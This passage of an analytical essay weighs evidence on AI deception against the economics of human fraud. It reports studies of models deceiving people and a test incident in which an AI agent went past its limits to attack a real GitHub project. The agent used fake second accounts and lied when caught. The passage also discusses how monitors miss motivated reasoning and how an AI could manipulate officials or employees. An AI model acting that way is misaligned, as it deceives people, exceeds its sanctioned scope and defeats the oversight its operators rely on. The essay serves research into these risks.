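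At the end, participants rated both partners. On average they trusted the model more (p = 0.007, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if people trusted the two equally). The gap was clearest on questions about confiding in the partner (p = 0.004). The model also scored higher on whether the partner would keep promises, but that gap could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.076). Daniel needs both kinds of trust, because Ruth has to enjoy talking to him and also believe her money will come back.

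On the last day, 46% of participants installed the harmless app that the model recommended, and 18% installed the one that the human recommended.

### How much the compliance result proves

Gressel and colleagues call the difference in compliance significant, but they report only percentages, with no statistical test. With 22 participants, the percentages almost certainly mean that ten people complied with one partner's request and four with the other's. Everyone received both requests, so only the people who installed exactly one app provide evidence about which partner was more persuasive. An exact test gives the chance of a split at least this uneven among them if each had been equally likely to install either app. The result depends on how many people installed both apps, which the researchers don't report.

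| Installed both apps | Only the model's app | Only the human's app | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

The difference is significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05 only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the model's. The model succeeded in ten of 22 attempts, so its true success rate among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 68%.

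The rates also leave out ten people who enrolled but withdrew for lack of time or interest. A real fraudster would lose such people too. If we count them as refusals, the rates fall to 31% and 13%.

The comparison is harder to interpret because the two requests were different. The human partners recommended a puzzle app, while the model's character asked for help with an app that the participant had been hearing about for two days. People may install an app more readily as a favour to a friend than for amusement, whether a human or a model asks. Gressel and colleagues could have separated the effect of the partner from the effect of the request by swapping the apps for half of the participants.

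The human partners weren't practised fraudsters either, and Gressel and colleagues expect that real ones would do better. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model, so by the seventh day they had talked with it much more than with the human partners. The model may have won more trust because it was more available rather than more skilful. Availability would still help in a real fraud, since a compound worker with 100 conversations can't attend to each one all day.

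*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) cites the 46% and 18% figures as "direct empirical evidence" that AI already outperforms human operators, although none of the human partners was a scam operator. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

Other features of the experiment probably raised compliance with both partners. Both said they were part of the study team, so participants could assume that a university backed the request. Ruth has no such assurance about Daniel. The rule about 15 minutes a day also kept people in conversations they might otherwise have dropped in the first few days, when real fraudsters lose most of their targets.

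After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, which makes earlier oddities look obvious. But if the partners had been indistinguishable, only about 11 participants would have guessed right. The researchers did give a hint by saying that the AI's purpose was to build trust, which pointed to the warmer partner. Even so, participants had evidently noticed real differences but had no reason to ask what caused them. A warning at the start that some online partners are machines might have protected many of them.

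Larger experiments from 2026 have been much shorter. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 263 people made decisions with advice from either a human or a language model, and the researchers didn't tell them which. The study had 12 times as many participants as the WhatsApp experiment, but the session took about 40 minutes. Nearly half of the people advised by a model got one because no human partner had turned up within three minutes.

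A longer experiment would also need many more people. If the true rates were 46% for a model and 36% for a human, researchers would need about 380 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each person would have to chat with a deceptive partner for weeks, and an ethics board might reasonably refuse to approve that. Gressel and colleagues stopped at seven days partly to keep participants from becoming too attached.

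### Why content filters missed the friendship

A company that provides a model could try to detect this kind of use by screening messages. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that developers use for this. They couldn't ethically send real victims' chats to outside companies, so they had a model write 250 week-long conversations covering only contact and trust-building. Experts on these scams checked 40% of them. For comparison, the model wrote tax scams, e-commerce scams and ordinary chats. They counted a conversation as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it.

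| Share of 250 conversations flagged | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

None of the three filters caught a romance-baiting conversation for the right reason. OpenAI's filter flagged the most, 47, but every flag was a mistake. For example, it classed an affectionate joke about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. The other two filters flagged only a few conversations, also by mistake.

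OpenAI's and Google's filters screen mainly for abusive language, which a friendly fraudster avoids. Llama Guard also screens for signs of crime, and it flagged most of the tax scams because they contained threats and demands. The romance-baiting conversations had not yet reached a demand for money.

A stricter filter, like stricter payment warnings, would raise more false alarms, because friends also ask each other about meals and sleep. If 100 out of a million chats were romance-baiting, a filter that caught 90 of them but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag nearly 10,000 innocent chats. Gressel and colleagues suggest looking instead for patterns across a whole conversation, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investment. However, scam compounds usually pass the victim to a senior scammer before that talk begins. If the senior scammer writes his own messages, the model's provider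 never sees the part about money.

Asking the models directly didn't reveal that they were AI. The researchers put five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", to three models instructed to stay in character. They asked each model every question 20 times, and none of the 300 replies disclosed that it came from an AI. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

### Models that pose as victims

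In scam-baiting, someone poses as a victim to waste fraudsters' time or gather information about them. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) evaluated a system in which a ChatGPT-based model wrote the victim's emails. Over five months, the system started conversations with 2,638 addresses that scammers had used, to try to identify the bank accounts their money mules controlled.

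Scammers answered the first message in 48.7% of these conversations. About half of the addresses that didn't reply had already stopped working, so the reply rate among working addresses was closer to two-thirds. Opening messages that got a reply were shorter, averaging 226 characters compared with 551 for those that didn't.

Siadati and colleagues report that scammers gave away financial details in about 32% of the conversations in which they replied, and in 17.7% of all conversations. The paper also gives inconsistent counts of successful conversations, with 466 in one passage (36% of the 1,285 scammers who replied) and 509 and 33 in two others. The data came from a company under a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders can't easily check which count is right.

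For 120 days, operators read the model's messages before sending them but did not edit them. For another 34 days they could edit the messages, and they sent 69% unchanged. Scammers disclosed details at nearly the same rate in both periods (17.8% without editing and 17.3% with it), so the model apparently needed little help with wording. Disclosures took an average of 8.9 days in the first period and 3.8 in the second, a difference Siadati and colleagues attribute to the human editors. But the second period was much shorter, which may have left less time for slow disclosures to appear.

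The 17.7% and 32% figures aren't comparable with the 46% from the WhatsApp experiment. A scammer who sends an account number thinks he is about to be paid, so the model only has to pass as a victim and doesn't have to talk him into anything against his interests. The results are good evidence that a model can maintain a false identity by email, but much weaker evidence that it can persuade.

The conversations also had few messages for how long they lasted. Those that got a reply averaged 10.6 days but only 13.4 messages. The longest lasted 139 days and had 20 messages, about one a week. A model can keep its story consistent more easily at that pace than in the daily chats Daniel had with Ruth.

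### Seven weeks of CHATTERBOX

*Victim as a Service* describes CHATTERBOX, a system that held much denser conversations. Its developers at UC San Diego created social media accounts for 37 fictional Americans and waited for scammers to write to them. Between 7 July and 25 August 2025, 4,725 accounts wrote, and the system talked with 568 of them. Conversations of at least ten turns averaged 44 messages and 7.8 days. The longest had 487 messages, and one conversation lasted 46 days.

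Earlier versions of the system made mistakes that could have exposed it. Some models refused to play a victim who gives out personal details, or wrote so stiffly that scammers asked whether they were talking to an AI. Another filled its replies with emoticons. Without access to the current time, the software wished people good morning in the evening and discussed weekend plans in the middle of the week. The developers had to supply the local time and give each character working hours.

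Most scammers tested whether their target was real, often by saying that the internet was full of fakes and asking outright. They asked for a selfie in a fifth of the conversations. The developers had prepared artificial selfies, but the system could not speak, make a video call or produce a screenshot, so a scammer who insisted on one of these could have discovered that the target was not real.

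Scammers asked to move to another app in 63% of conversations. The system could move only to WhatsApp, and it did so in about a third of conversations. Conversations that moved typically ran to between 55 and 73 messages, compared with about 20 for those that stayed where they began. The private app may have helped keep scammers interested, but scammers who were already interested were also more likely to agree to use WhatsApp.

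People supervised the system closely. They chose which scammers it answered and approved the first ten exchanges. After that, they checked in at least once for every ten messages from the scammer, and they approved each selfie and each move to WhatsApp. A person reviewed every message in Siadati and colleagues' system, and even in the WhatsApp experiment someone read the chats twice a day. These projects show that a model can write nearly all of a long deception, but none tested a model working without human supervision.

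The model behind CHATTERBOX cost $72.61 in a month, or just over $2 a day. At that rate, seven weeks would cost about $119, or 21 cents for each scammer the system talked with. Compound insiders had said that trafficked workers were cheaper than paid access to models. CHATTERBOX sent about 214 messages a day. If a compound worker sends five times as many, a model could write them at CHATTERBOX's rates for about $12 a day, not counting phones, internet connections and supervision. Whether a captive worker costs less depends on how much the compound spends on food, guards and bribes.

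### Whether bots cost scammers anything

*Game of Phones* (2026) argues that existing defences place almost no burden on scammers, since a scammer whose call is blocked dials the next number. Bots that keep scammers talking are meant to change that, and they don't always need a language model. Siadati and colleagues mention a phone bot called Lenny that stalls callers with a fixed set of recordings. If recordings can hold a scammer's attention, a long call is weak evidence that a bot is sophisticated.

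We know less about whether these bots reduce fraud. Siadati and colleagues report that Netsafe, the New Zealand organisation that runs an email bot called Re:Scam, judged the bot by the length and variety of its conversations and by anecdotes. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) finds that researchers still mostly measure how engaging such bots are. Time a scammer spends on a bot helps potential victims only if he would otherwise have spent it on them.

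Daniel spends £300 worth of time on each target and takes £4,000 on average. If nine out of ten targets were bots that he couldn't recognise, the average would fall to £400, and the fraud would still make a small profit. If software did the same work for £2 a target, the bots would add very little to his costs.

Some scammers already use language models. One sent CHATTERBOX a message in Chinese asking for help improving a sentence, apparently having meant to send the message to a language model. When models write for both sides, we may not learn how either would do against a person, even if the conversation goes on for weeks.

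### Phishing emails written by AI

Phishing takes much less time than building a false friendship, so researchers can test it on more people. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) got several of six leading models to write phishing emails despite their safeguards. They then tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers and deceived about 12 of them (11%).

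That 11% rate falls within the range found in the San Diego hospital trial, where between 1.8% and 30.8% of staff clicked depending on the email's subject, so it doesn't show that AI writes better phishing emails than people do. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to send similar people emails on the same subject, some written by a model and some by a skilled human. The result matters more for what it implies about cost and access, because someone who writes poor English could use a model to send the same emails.

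A model can also tailor each email to its reader. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants rated how convincing AI-written messages were, giving them 60 out of 100 on average. The most personalised messages scored nearly eight points higher than the least personalised, and each step up in personalisation raised by about 28% the odds that people would choose to open the link. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), which used 35 AI-written emails, readers were similarly less suspicious of the more personal ones.

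Both experiments asked people to judge messages. Participants in *Engineered Persuasion* chose to open the link in 36.9% of cases, but they had agreed to evaluate emails for a study and risked nothing by opening it. A busy clerk might click more often because she is not thinking about fraud, or less often because she never reads the email.

### Simulated victims

Researchers can avoid deceiving anyone by having a second model play the victim. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models play both scammer and victim in 18,648 conversations in English and Chinese. They based the scenarios on ten types of fraud that China's Ministry of Public Security has described. Each conversation lasted up to ten turns, and two people checked how it ended.

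The scammer succeeded in only 4.1% to 5.4% of conversations, depending on the language. In about a third, the victim recognised the scam, and in 30% to 41% the conversation reached its limit without a result. Most of the rest ended because a model's safety rules stopped it from continuing. Yuan and colleagues left out OpenAI's GPT models because they refused from the first turn to play the scammer.

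They warn against reading these success rates as estimates of how well real scams work. Their instructions told the victim that the situation might be suspicious, which real fraudsters try to hide. A model playing a victim has also learnt from a great deal of writing about scams, and it loses no real money when it agrees to pay. The rate among people could therefore be higher or lower than 5%.

A simulated victim also can't show what makes long frauds work. A model can write as if it had spent months befriending the scammer and had already sent him £40,000, but a ten-turn conversation is too short to build such a relationship, and the model loses nothing by ending it.

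Simulations are more useful for comparing tactics and for finding out which models will take part in a scam. Yuan and colleagues found that the scammer used urgency in 78% of English conversations and 51% of Chinese ones, and that victims often responded by asking for more time. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), a model played a marketplace seller who takes payment in advance for goods he will never send. A plain description of the scam was enough to get models to run it, without any trick to bypass their safeguards.

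## AI agents that tried to deceive people without being told to

The models that befriended volunteers on WhatsApp and kept scammers talking by email lied because researchers had told them to. Those experiments measured how well a model deceives, but couldn't measure how readily it deceives when nobody has asked it to. Evidence of that has to come from tests in which a model is given a different task and could do it honestly or admit that it has failed.

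OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 describes an early example. In a test, the model asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out robots. The worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot. The testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle. This was a single lie in a short exchange, so it provides little evidence about deception over days or weeks.

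### Lies over a long series of tasks

*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a much longer job. An agent called the performer worked through 14 consulting tasks for a fictional start-up, from estimating market size to planning the launch. Later tasks built on earlier ones, so an invented figure in one report could force the performer to invent more in the next. A supervisor agent read each attempt and either accepted it or sent it back with comments.

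The software sometimes made the job harder, for example by giving the performer conflicting goals or taking away information. In a mild case, part of a customer survey was missing. In a critical one, all the original research was lost, and the performer could either admit this or make something up. After the last task, an auditor searched the full history for deception, because a claim that looks fine by itself may contradict one from several tasks earlier.

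Xu and colleagues tested 11 models. Some deceived more than others, and deception increased with pressure. Models that had seemed honest in short tests could deceive substantially in this test. The researchers also found what they call chains of deception, in which one misstatement leads to more serious ones.

The supervisor's trust in the performer fell as the deception continued, whereas Daniel's lies made Ruth trust him more. The lost data could explain both the deception and the fall in trust, since it makes the work worse and makes the performer more likely to invent things. Language models also often state false things by mistake, which an auditor may struggle to distinguish from deliberate invention. Because the supervisor was also software, the simulation doesn't show whether a human manager would have noticed the deception.

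### Thirty-four hours on GitHub

On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a case in which AI agents targeted real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a security exercise in which agents had to find protected data in a simulated computer network. In ten of the 122 runs, which used seven models, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

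One Mythos 5 agent took the most serious actions. According to The Hacker News, it searched the internet for anything related to the exercise and, on the code-sharing site GitHub, found a project whose name happened to match a word used in it. The agent wrongly concluded that it could reach its target by getting harmful code into software that one developer maintained. It studied the people involved, then offered the project a working bug fix with the harmful code hidden inside.

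Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the code and warned the maintainer. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which relays a Reuters report, the agent then changed the code, claimed that the harmful part was accidentally left over from private testing, and kept insisting that the maintainer accept the change. The agent also used a second account to pose as a user of the software who had reviewed the change and thought it would be helpful.

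The first account then thanked the second for its independent check. The Record reports that the agent timed its fake endorsements to look like separate opinions. It also sent messages and files to developers under invented names. The agent spent 34 hours on the attempt, but the maintainer refused the change. AISI has found no evidence that the agent's actions caused harm.

### What the testers had allowed

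AISI switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks and gave the agents open internet access to download tools. It did not tell them to avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. In some runs, an error in the task description made the task appear impossible within the intended limits. This may have encouraged rule-breaking, but AISI found that some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way.

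The Hacker News warns that 17 actions against two is "a count, not a rate", but AISI also gives the number of runs. Mythos 5 took at least one unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs.

Even these rates are unreliable, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these, so one agent's decision may have raised the count for several runs. The agents coordinated a little over a few days without anyone arranging it. Some of the researchers Levy and colleagues consulted thought many copies of a system would find it hard to coordinate over a long period.

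### Whether Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was real

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was deceiving "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it believed they were, the incident is weaker evidence that it would knowingly deceive a real person. On 23 October, AISI published a follow-up on this question, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

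When the record of an agent's task becomes too long for the model to process at once, software replaces the earlier part with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

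After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The prohibition made far more difference than the facts about who would be harmed, which suggests that AISI's failure to forbid such attacks in the original test mattered a good deal.

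The model's answers to direct questions don't prove that it had the harm in mind while it was attacking. People show a similar gap. In Hofling's study, nearly all the nurses asked about a doctor's order said they would refuse it, but nearly all those who received it set out to obey. A direct question makes someone judge an action, which a person or model in the middle of a task may never do. Järviniemi and colleagues read the reasoning that the models wrote as they worked, and found explicit thought about harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the attacks, depending on the model.

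When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. For example, it took the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Careless mistakes would probably have gone both ways, so this one-sidedness is their best evidence for what they call motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion allows it to carry on.

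The replays have their own weakness, because the maintainer in them really was simulated. A model that suspected this was right, and might have behaved differently with a real person. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it was too aware of being in a simulation. The same problem makes good behaviour hard to interpret. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never attacked, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it recognised that its behaviour was being tested.

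### How far other models do the same

Anthropic published its own assessment on the same day. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays from a chosen point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% can't be compared with the 21% of original runs that contained an unsanctioned action, because the replays began at a point where the agent had been failing at the exercise for some time and from which it was known to have attacked.

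Järviniemi and colleagues found that the problem was more widespread. In their replays, six of the seven models, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. The two teams started their replays in different ways and may have compared Mythos 5 with different models, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

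On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But an agent can attack software without lying to anyone, so the finding doesn't show how often the models deceive people.

Anthropic had also disclosed four earlier incidents in which its models acted against real targets during security tests. Anthropic says the testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. The models had more reason in those tests to think that nobody real was involved, so the incidents are weaker evidence that they are inclined to harm real people.

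### How skilful the deception was

Most of what the Mythos 5 agent did resembles human fraud. Its two accounts supported each other, as the false lawyer and the false chief executive did in the New York case, and it blamed an accident when someone caught it. But it didn't build trust first. It put harmful code in its first contribution, which it sent from a new account, whereas the person or group behind Jia Tan contributed honest work to XZ Utils for more than two years before adding a backdoor. We can't tell whether the agent would have taken time to build trust in a longer test.

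The best evidence of the agent's skill is its effect on Demir, who didn't realise he was arguing with an AI. He was right about the code, but he told Reuters that he began to doubt himself after both accounts disagreed with him. He settled the matter with a test the agent had no control over. He ran the code in an isolated environment and used Claude, another Anthropic model, to help him evaluate it.

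Other evidence suggests poor judgement. The agent had chosen a project unrelated to the exercise, so it would have gained nothing even if the maintainer had believed it. The Hacker News describes its reasoning as "wrong at every link" but its execution as competent. A single failure is also weak evidence of how often such an attempt would work, and AISI thought the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

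### What the agent was trying to do

The agent deceived people to finish a task AISI had given it. AISI saw no sign that any of the agents tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's systems. The incident is therefore good evidence that a model may deceive people when honest methods fail, at least under permissive conditions. It is not evidence for the more worrying possibility that a model would form its own aim and hide it from its operators for months.

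Motivated reasoning could make either kind of deception harder to catch. Companies use software to monitor what their agents write and do, and a monitor that reads "the maintainer is simulated" in an agent's reasoning may treat that claim as true and fail to flag the deception. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's conclusion that, for this reason, one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in an earlier incident. However, Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour in the GitHub attack immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, is to review the transcripts.

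AISI discovered the attack because its security team noticed data leaving a test system through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then read what the agent had been doing. AISI had not been watching for deception. Demir and the maintainer could see only two strangers defending a piece of code, and they might never have learned that both were the same AI agent if the security team hadn't noticed the data leaving.

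## What carries over from human fraud to AI and what does not

Much of how human fraud works follows from the time a fraudster loses on people who talk to him but never pay. Software can nearly remove this loss. The Mythos 5 agent spent 34 hours on a software project that had nothing to do with its task, and a human fraudster who chose targets that badly would soon go broke.

### Why fraudsters tell implausible stories

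Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asked why people who lie about everything else in an email say they are from the one country that everybody associates with email fraud. On a website that collects scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the promised money and another 34% named other West African countries. Herley argues that sending the email costs almost nothing, while dealing with each reply takes hours. The fraudster therefore wants replies only from people who will go on to pay, and an absurd story puts off most of the others.

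Suppose a share *d* of the population would pay, each payer brings a net gain *G*, and each person who replies but never pays costs *C*. If a story draws in a share *t* of the payers and a share *f* of everyone else, the fraudster breaks even when

*t* / *f* = (1 − *d*) / *d* × *C* / *G*.

Suppose 1 person in 1,000 would pay $2,000 and each false lead costs the fraudster $20. There are 999 non-payers for each payer, and a false lead costs 1% of what a payer brings in, so to break even the story has to attract payers about ten times as readily as other people (999 × 0.01 ≈ 10). If a false lead costs $0.20, the required ratio falls to about 0.1, and the fraudster makes money even if everybody replies.

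The table applies this to 100,000 people, 100 of whom would pay. The numbers of replies are invented.

| Story | Payers who reply | Others who reply | Profit at $20 per false lead | Profit at $0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd | 50 | 999 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| Plausible | 80 | 9,990 | −$40,000 | $158,000 |
| Everyone replies | 100 | 99,900 | −$1.8 million | $180,000 |

At a cost of $20, only the absurd story makes a profit. At 20 cents it earns the least, so a fraudster with cheap software should tell more believable stories. Goregaokar, a software engineer, makes much the same prediction in McKenzie's podcast episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*. He thinks people who felt safe because they could see through the Nigerian email will lose that protection as elaborate cons become cheap.

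A fraudster who can estimate each person's chance of paying should, like Daniel, pursue more people as his costs fall. Here the lowest chance worth pursuing is about 1 in 100 when an attempt costs $20 and 1 in 10,000 when it costs 20 cents. Lower costs also make him less likely to run out of money before he finds a victim. In one of Herley's examples, an attacker with $10,000 spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average. He has about a 60% chance of running out of money before his first success. At 20 cents an attempt, he could afford 50,000 attempts and would almost certainly find a victim.

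Herley suggested feeding fraudsters plausible fake targets, which is the idea behind scam-baiting bots. As in Daniel's case, such fakes do much less harm to a fraudster whose software lets him pursue each false lead with little effort.

Herley's claim that Nigerian scam emails are deliberately incredible is less certain than his arithmetic. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that he counts how often emails mention Nigeria but has no data on which emails bring in money. Beginners may send the Nigerian story because it is familiar and takes little effort to send, while a few better-made emails earn more. flyingpenguin's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* calls Herley's argument circular and argues that victims go ahead, even after warnings, because they are overconfident. Simons and Chabris, in *Nobody's Fool*, agree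 with Herley. Either way, the break-even ratio applies to any fraud in which a failed attempt takes time or money. Scam compounds also filter people, but with questions instead of an absurd story.

### When only one person will do

Cheap contact helps an AI agent much less when it needs a particular official's approval. Herley remarks that "rich does not mean viable", since a fraudster gains nothing from a billionaire whose money he can't extract. Similarly, having the power to approve a request doesn't make an official easy to deceive. If he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving in, cutting the cost of an approach from $20 to 20 cents doesn't improve those odds, and a failed attempt may make him more suspicious.

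An AI's odds of manipulating an official improve greatly if any one of many would do, as with the 50,000 possible targets at M&S. Success rates from human fraud therefore understate its chances in such cases, but they overstate its chances with one named person because fraudsters drop the difficult targets.

An AI could also use its cheap labour to target the one official it needs. McKenzie expects more attacks in which somebody studies a target, works out what to say and builds a relationship before asking for anything. Someone posing as a Bloomberg reporter recently expressed interest in one of McKenzie's articles and invited him to a Zoom call, probably to trick him into installing malware, as had happened to the Axios maintainer.

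### Lasting help and a reputation to keep

A scammer needs his victim to believe him when she sends the money, and he loses little if she works out the truth a month later. An AI agent trying to keep an engineer quiet about odd log entries needs his cooperation every week. If there is a 2% chance each week that he changes his mind or tells a colleague, he has a 35% chance of staying quiet for a year. If two engineers have to stay quiet, each with the same independent risk, the chance falls to 12%.

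Figures for single payments overstate how easily an AI could get lasting help. People do cooperate with deceivers for years, as investors in Ponzi schemes did and as Christina Chapman did with the North Korean workers. But the investors thought they were getting richer and Chapman earned a monthly income, so an AI would probably have to offer something too. Human cases are a better guide when the AI needs someone to act only once, as when the Axios maintainer installed a program.

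A fraudster can make promises that will prove false within days, because by then he will have vanished and can start again under another name. An AI system that works for a company can't easily do this. If somebody catches it lying, the company can restrict it, and the developer can retrain or withdraw it. Such a system could therefore get away with less than most human fraudsters do. Madoff and Jia Tan are closer precedents because they had to keep people's trust, and for years they delivered what people expected of them.

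An agent has less need to stay trusted if it can act through throwaway accounts, as Mythos 5 did on GitHub. The same is true if its developer will soon replace it and it can achieve its aim before then.

### Assistants that people already use

An AI inside a product that people have chosen to use could do more than human fraud suggests. The Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped needed most of its staff to contact targets and build trust, but an assistant doesn't need to start with a message supposedly sent to a wrong number. It may already read the user's email and know about her sister's surgery.

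Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) describes how people could come to trust an AI assistant more widely than it deserves. It imagines an assistant that is reliably right about everyday matters where the user knows the truth. The user then starts to consult it on questions where she can't check the answer. Ruth reasoned the same way when she withdrew £340 and concluded that £40,000 would be safe. But Daniel had to pay for the £340 convincer, whereas an assistant builds its record by doing the job people gave it.

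Goregaokar and McKenzie recommend trusting only communication that you started yourself. That rule would have protected Priya from the man who claimed to work in her bank's fraud department. It gives no protection against a manipulative assistant, because the user starts the conversation.

The company that provides an AI assistant can usually read what it writes, whereas Daniel soon moved Ruth to a private app. Human fraud therefore overstates how much an AI could do undetected. OpenAI, for example, reconstructed Operation Date Bait from the scammers' ChatGPT accounts. But logs help only if a person or a program reads them and identifies the manipulation, and three commercial filters failed to detect romance-baiting. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run those models on private computers, where no provider sees the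 conversations.

### Many copies of one model

Herley assumes that each fraudster learns only from his own attempts, because criminals gain nothing by helping competitors. A fraudster might need hundreds of examples to learn to recognise likely payers, and those examples are scarce when few people pay. Real criminals share somewhat more than this, since mail fraudsters traded lists of people who had paid. Copies of one model could share far more if the software around them stored what each had learnt, so they could improve faster than human fraudsters have.

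Copies of a model share weaknesses. Suppose 1,000 separate gangs each have a 1% chance of being exposed this month. About ten will be caught, and the other 990 will carry on. Now suppose 1,000 copies of a model share a habit that gives them away, and there is a 1% chance that someone spots it this month. Probably none will be caught, but one discovery could stop them all. Human fraud continues after arrests partly because the gangs are separate, so its persistence overstates how well a deception run by one model would survive exposure.

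Herley also shows that differences between targets protect them. In one of his examples, the potential victims fall into 20 groups that each need a different kind of attack. The most profitable strategy then finds 17 times fewer victims than it would if one attack worked on everybody, because each group is too sparse to be worth much effort. A model that can write a new story for each group at almost no cost weakens this protection. An organisation would also weaken it by having copies of one model check all its requests, because a story that deceived one copy would probably deceive the rest.

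### Launderers and protectors

A fraudster who has persuaded a victim still has to get the money out, often through money mules. According to McKenzie, banks' monitoring forces criminals to reveal themselves or an accomplice, so many turn to gift cards and cryptocurrency instead. Sue-Lin Wong, who made the podcast series *Scam Inc*, told WBUR (2025) that the industry had become enormous because of social media, cryptocurrency and, increasingly, AI. If she is right, part of its growth came from easier payment rather than more persuasive messages.

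An AI that wanted money would face the same obstacles as human fraudsters. It would also lack the protection that scam compounds buy from officials and militias, at least until it had money and someone to deliver the bribes. Estimates based on human fraud would therefore overstate how long it could keep operating once the authorities noticed.

Fraudsters have to launder the money they take, and banks can trace the payments. An AI trying to persuade someone to approve a code change, or an employee to keep quiet, does not face these financial obstacles, so human fraud understates what an AI could achieve with aims like these.

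### Whether patience matters

Koorimannil's compound allowed four days per victim, and many frauds take the money on the first day. Thompson got watches from strangers after talking to them briefly. In a newspaper report that Patterson Smith reproduces, one victim mistook Thompson for an old acquaintance whose name he had forgotten, and thought the request for his watch was a joke. Like a fraudster posing as a chief executive, Thompson relied on trust that someone else had earned.

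Patience seems to matter most when the deceiver has no such trust to borrow and wants a large sum or lasting rights. Researchers don't know how much each extra week helps. No published experiment seems to have compared the same request made after a day, a week and a month. Criminal cases don't show this effect clearly either, because fraudsters probably spend longest on the people who look richest.

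Goregaokar describes a patient scam in which the attackers never befriend the victim. In his scenario, a plausible company interviews a programmer for a job and has her log in to sign a confidentiality agreement. The login page is fake and gives the attackers control of her email account. She doesn't get the job and thinks no more about it. For months, the attackers only read her messages. McKenzie adds that they could work out when she will next sell her house and wait until the money arrives. Thieves have usually sold or used stolen logins quickly, partly because reading everybody's email took too much work. A version of the scam reached at least five people in the Rust programming community within days of Goregaokar's article about it.

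Software can wait like this using very few resources. Waiting may also be safer for the manipulator than a long friendship, because the victim has no conversations that she could notice a contradiction in or mention to her family.

### Are people gullible?

*Not Born Yesterday* (Mercier, 2020) argues that people are good at deciding whom to trust and that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether they come from preachers, politicians or advertisers. If that is right, studying only successful frauds can make people seem easier to deceive than they are. Colleagues kept giving Mercier, a cognitive scientist, counterexamples, and according to Harkness (2020), he looked into each one and found more evidence for his own view. For example, most Germans were not won over by Hitler's speeches, and people who say the earth is flat rarely let it affect the rest of their lives.

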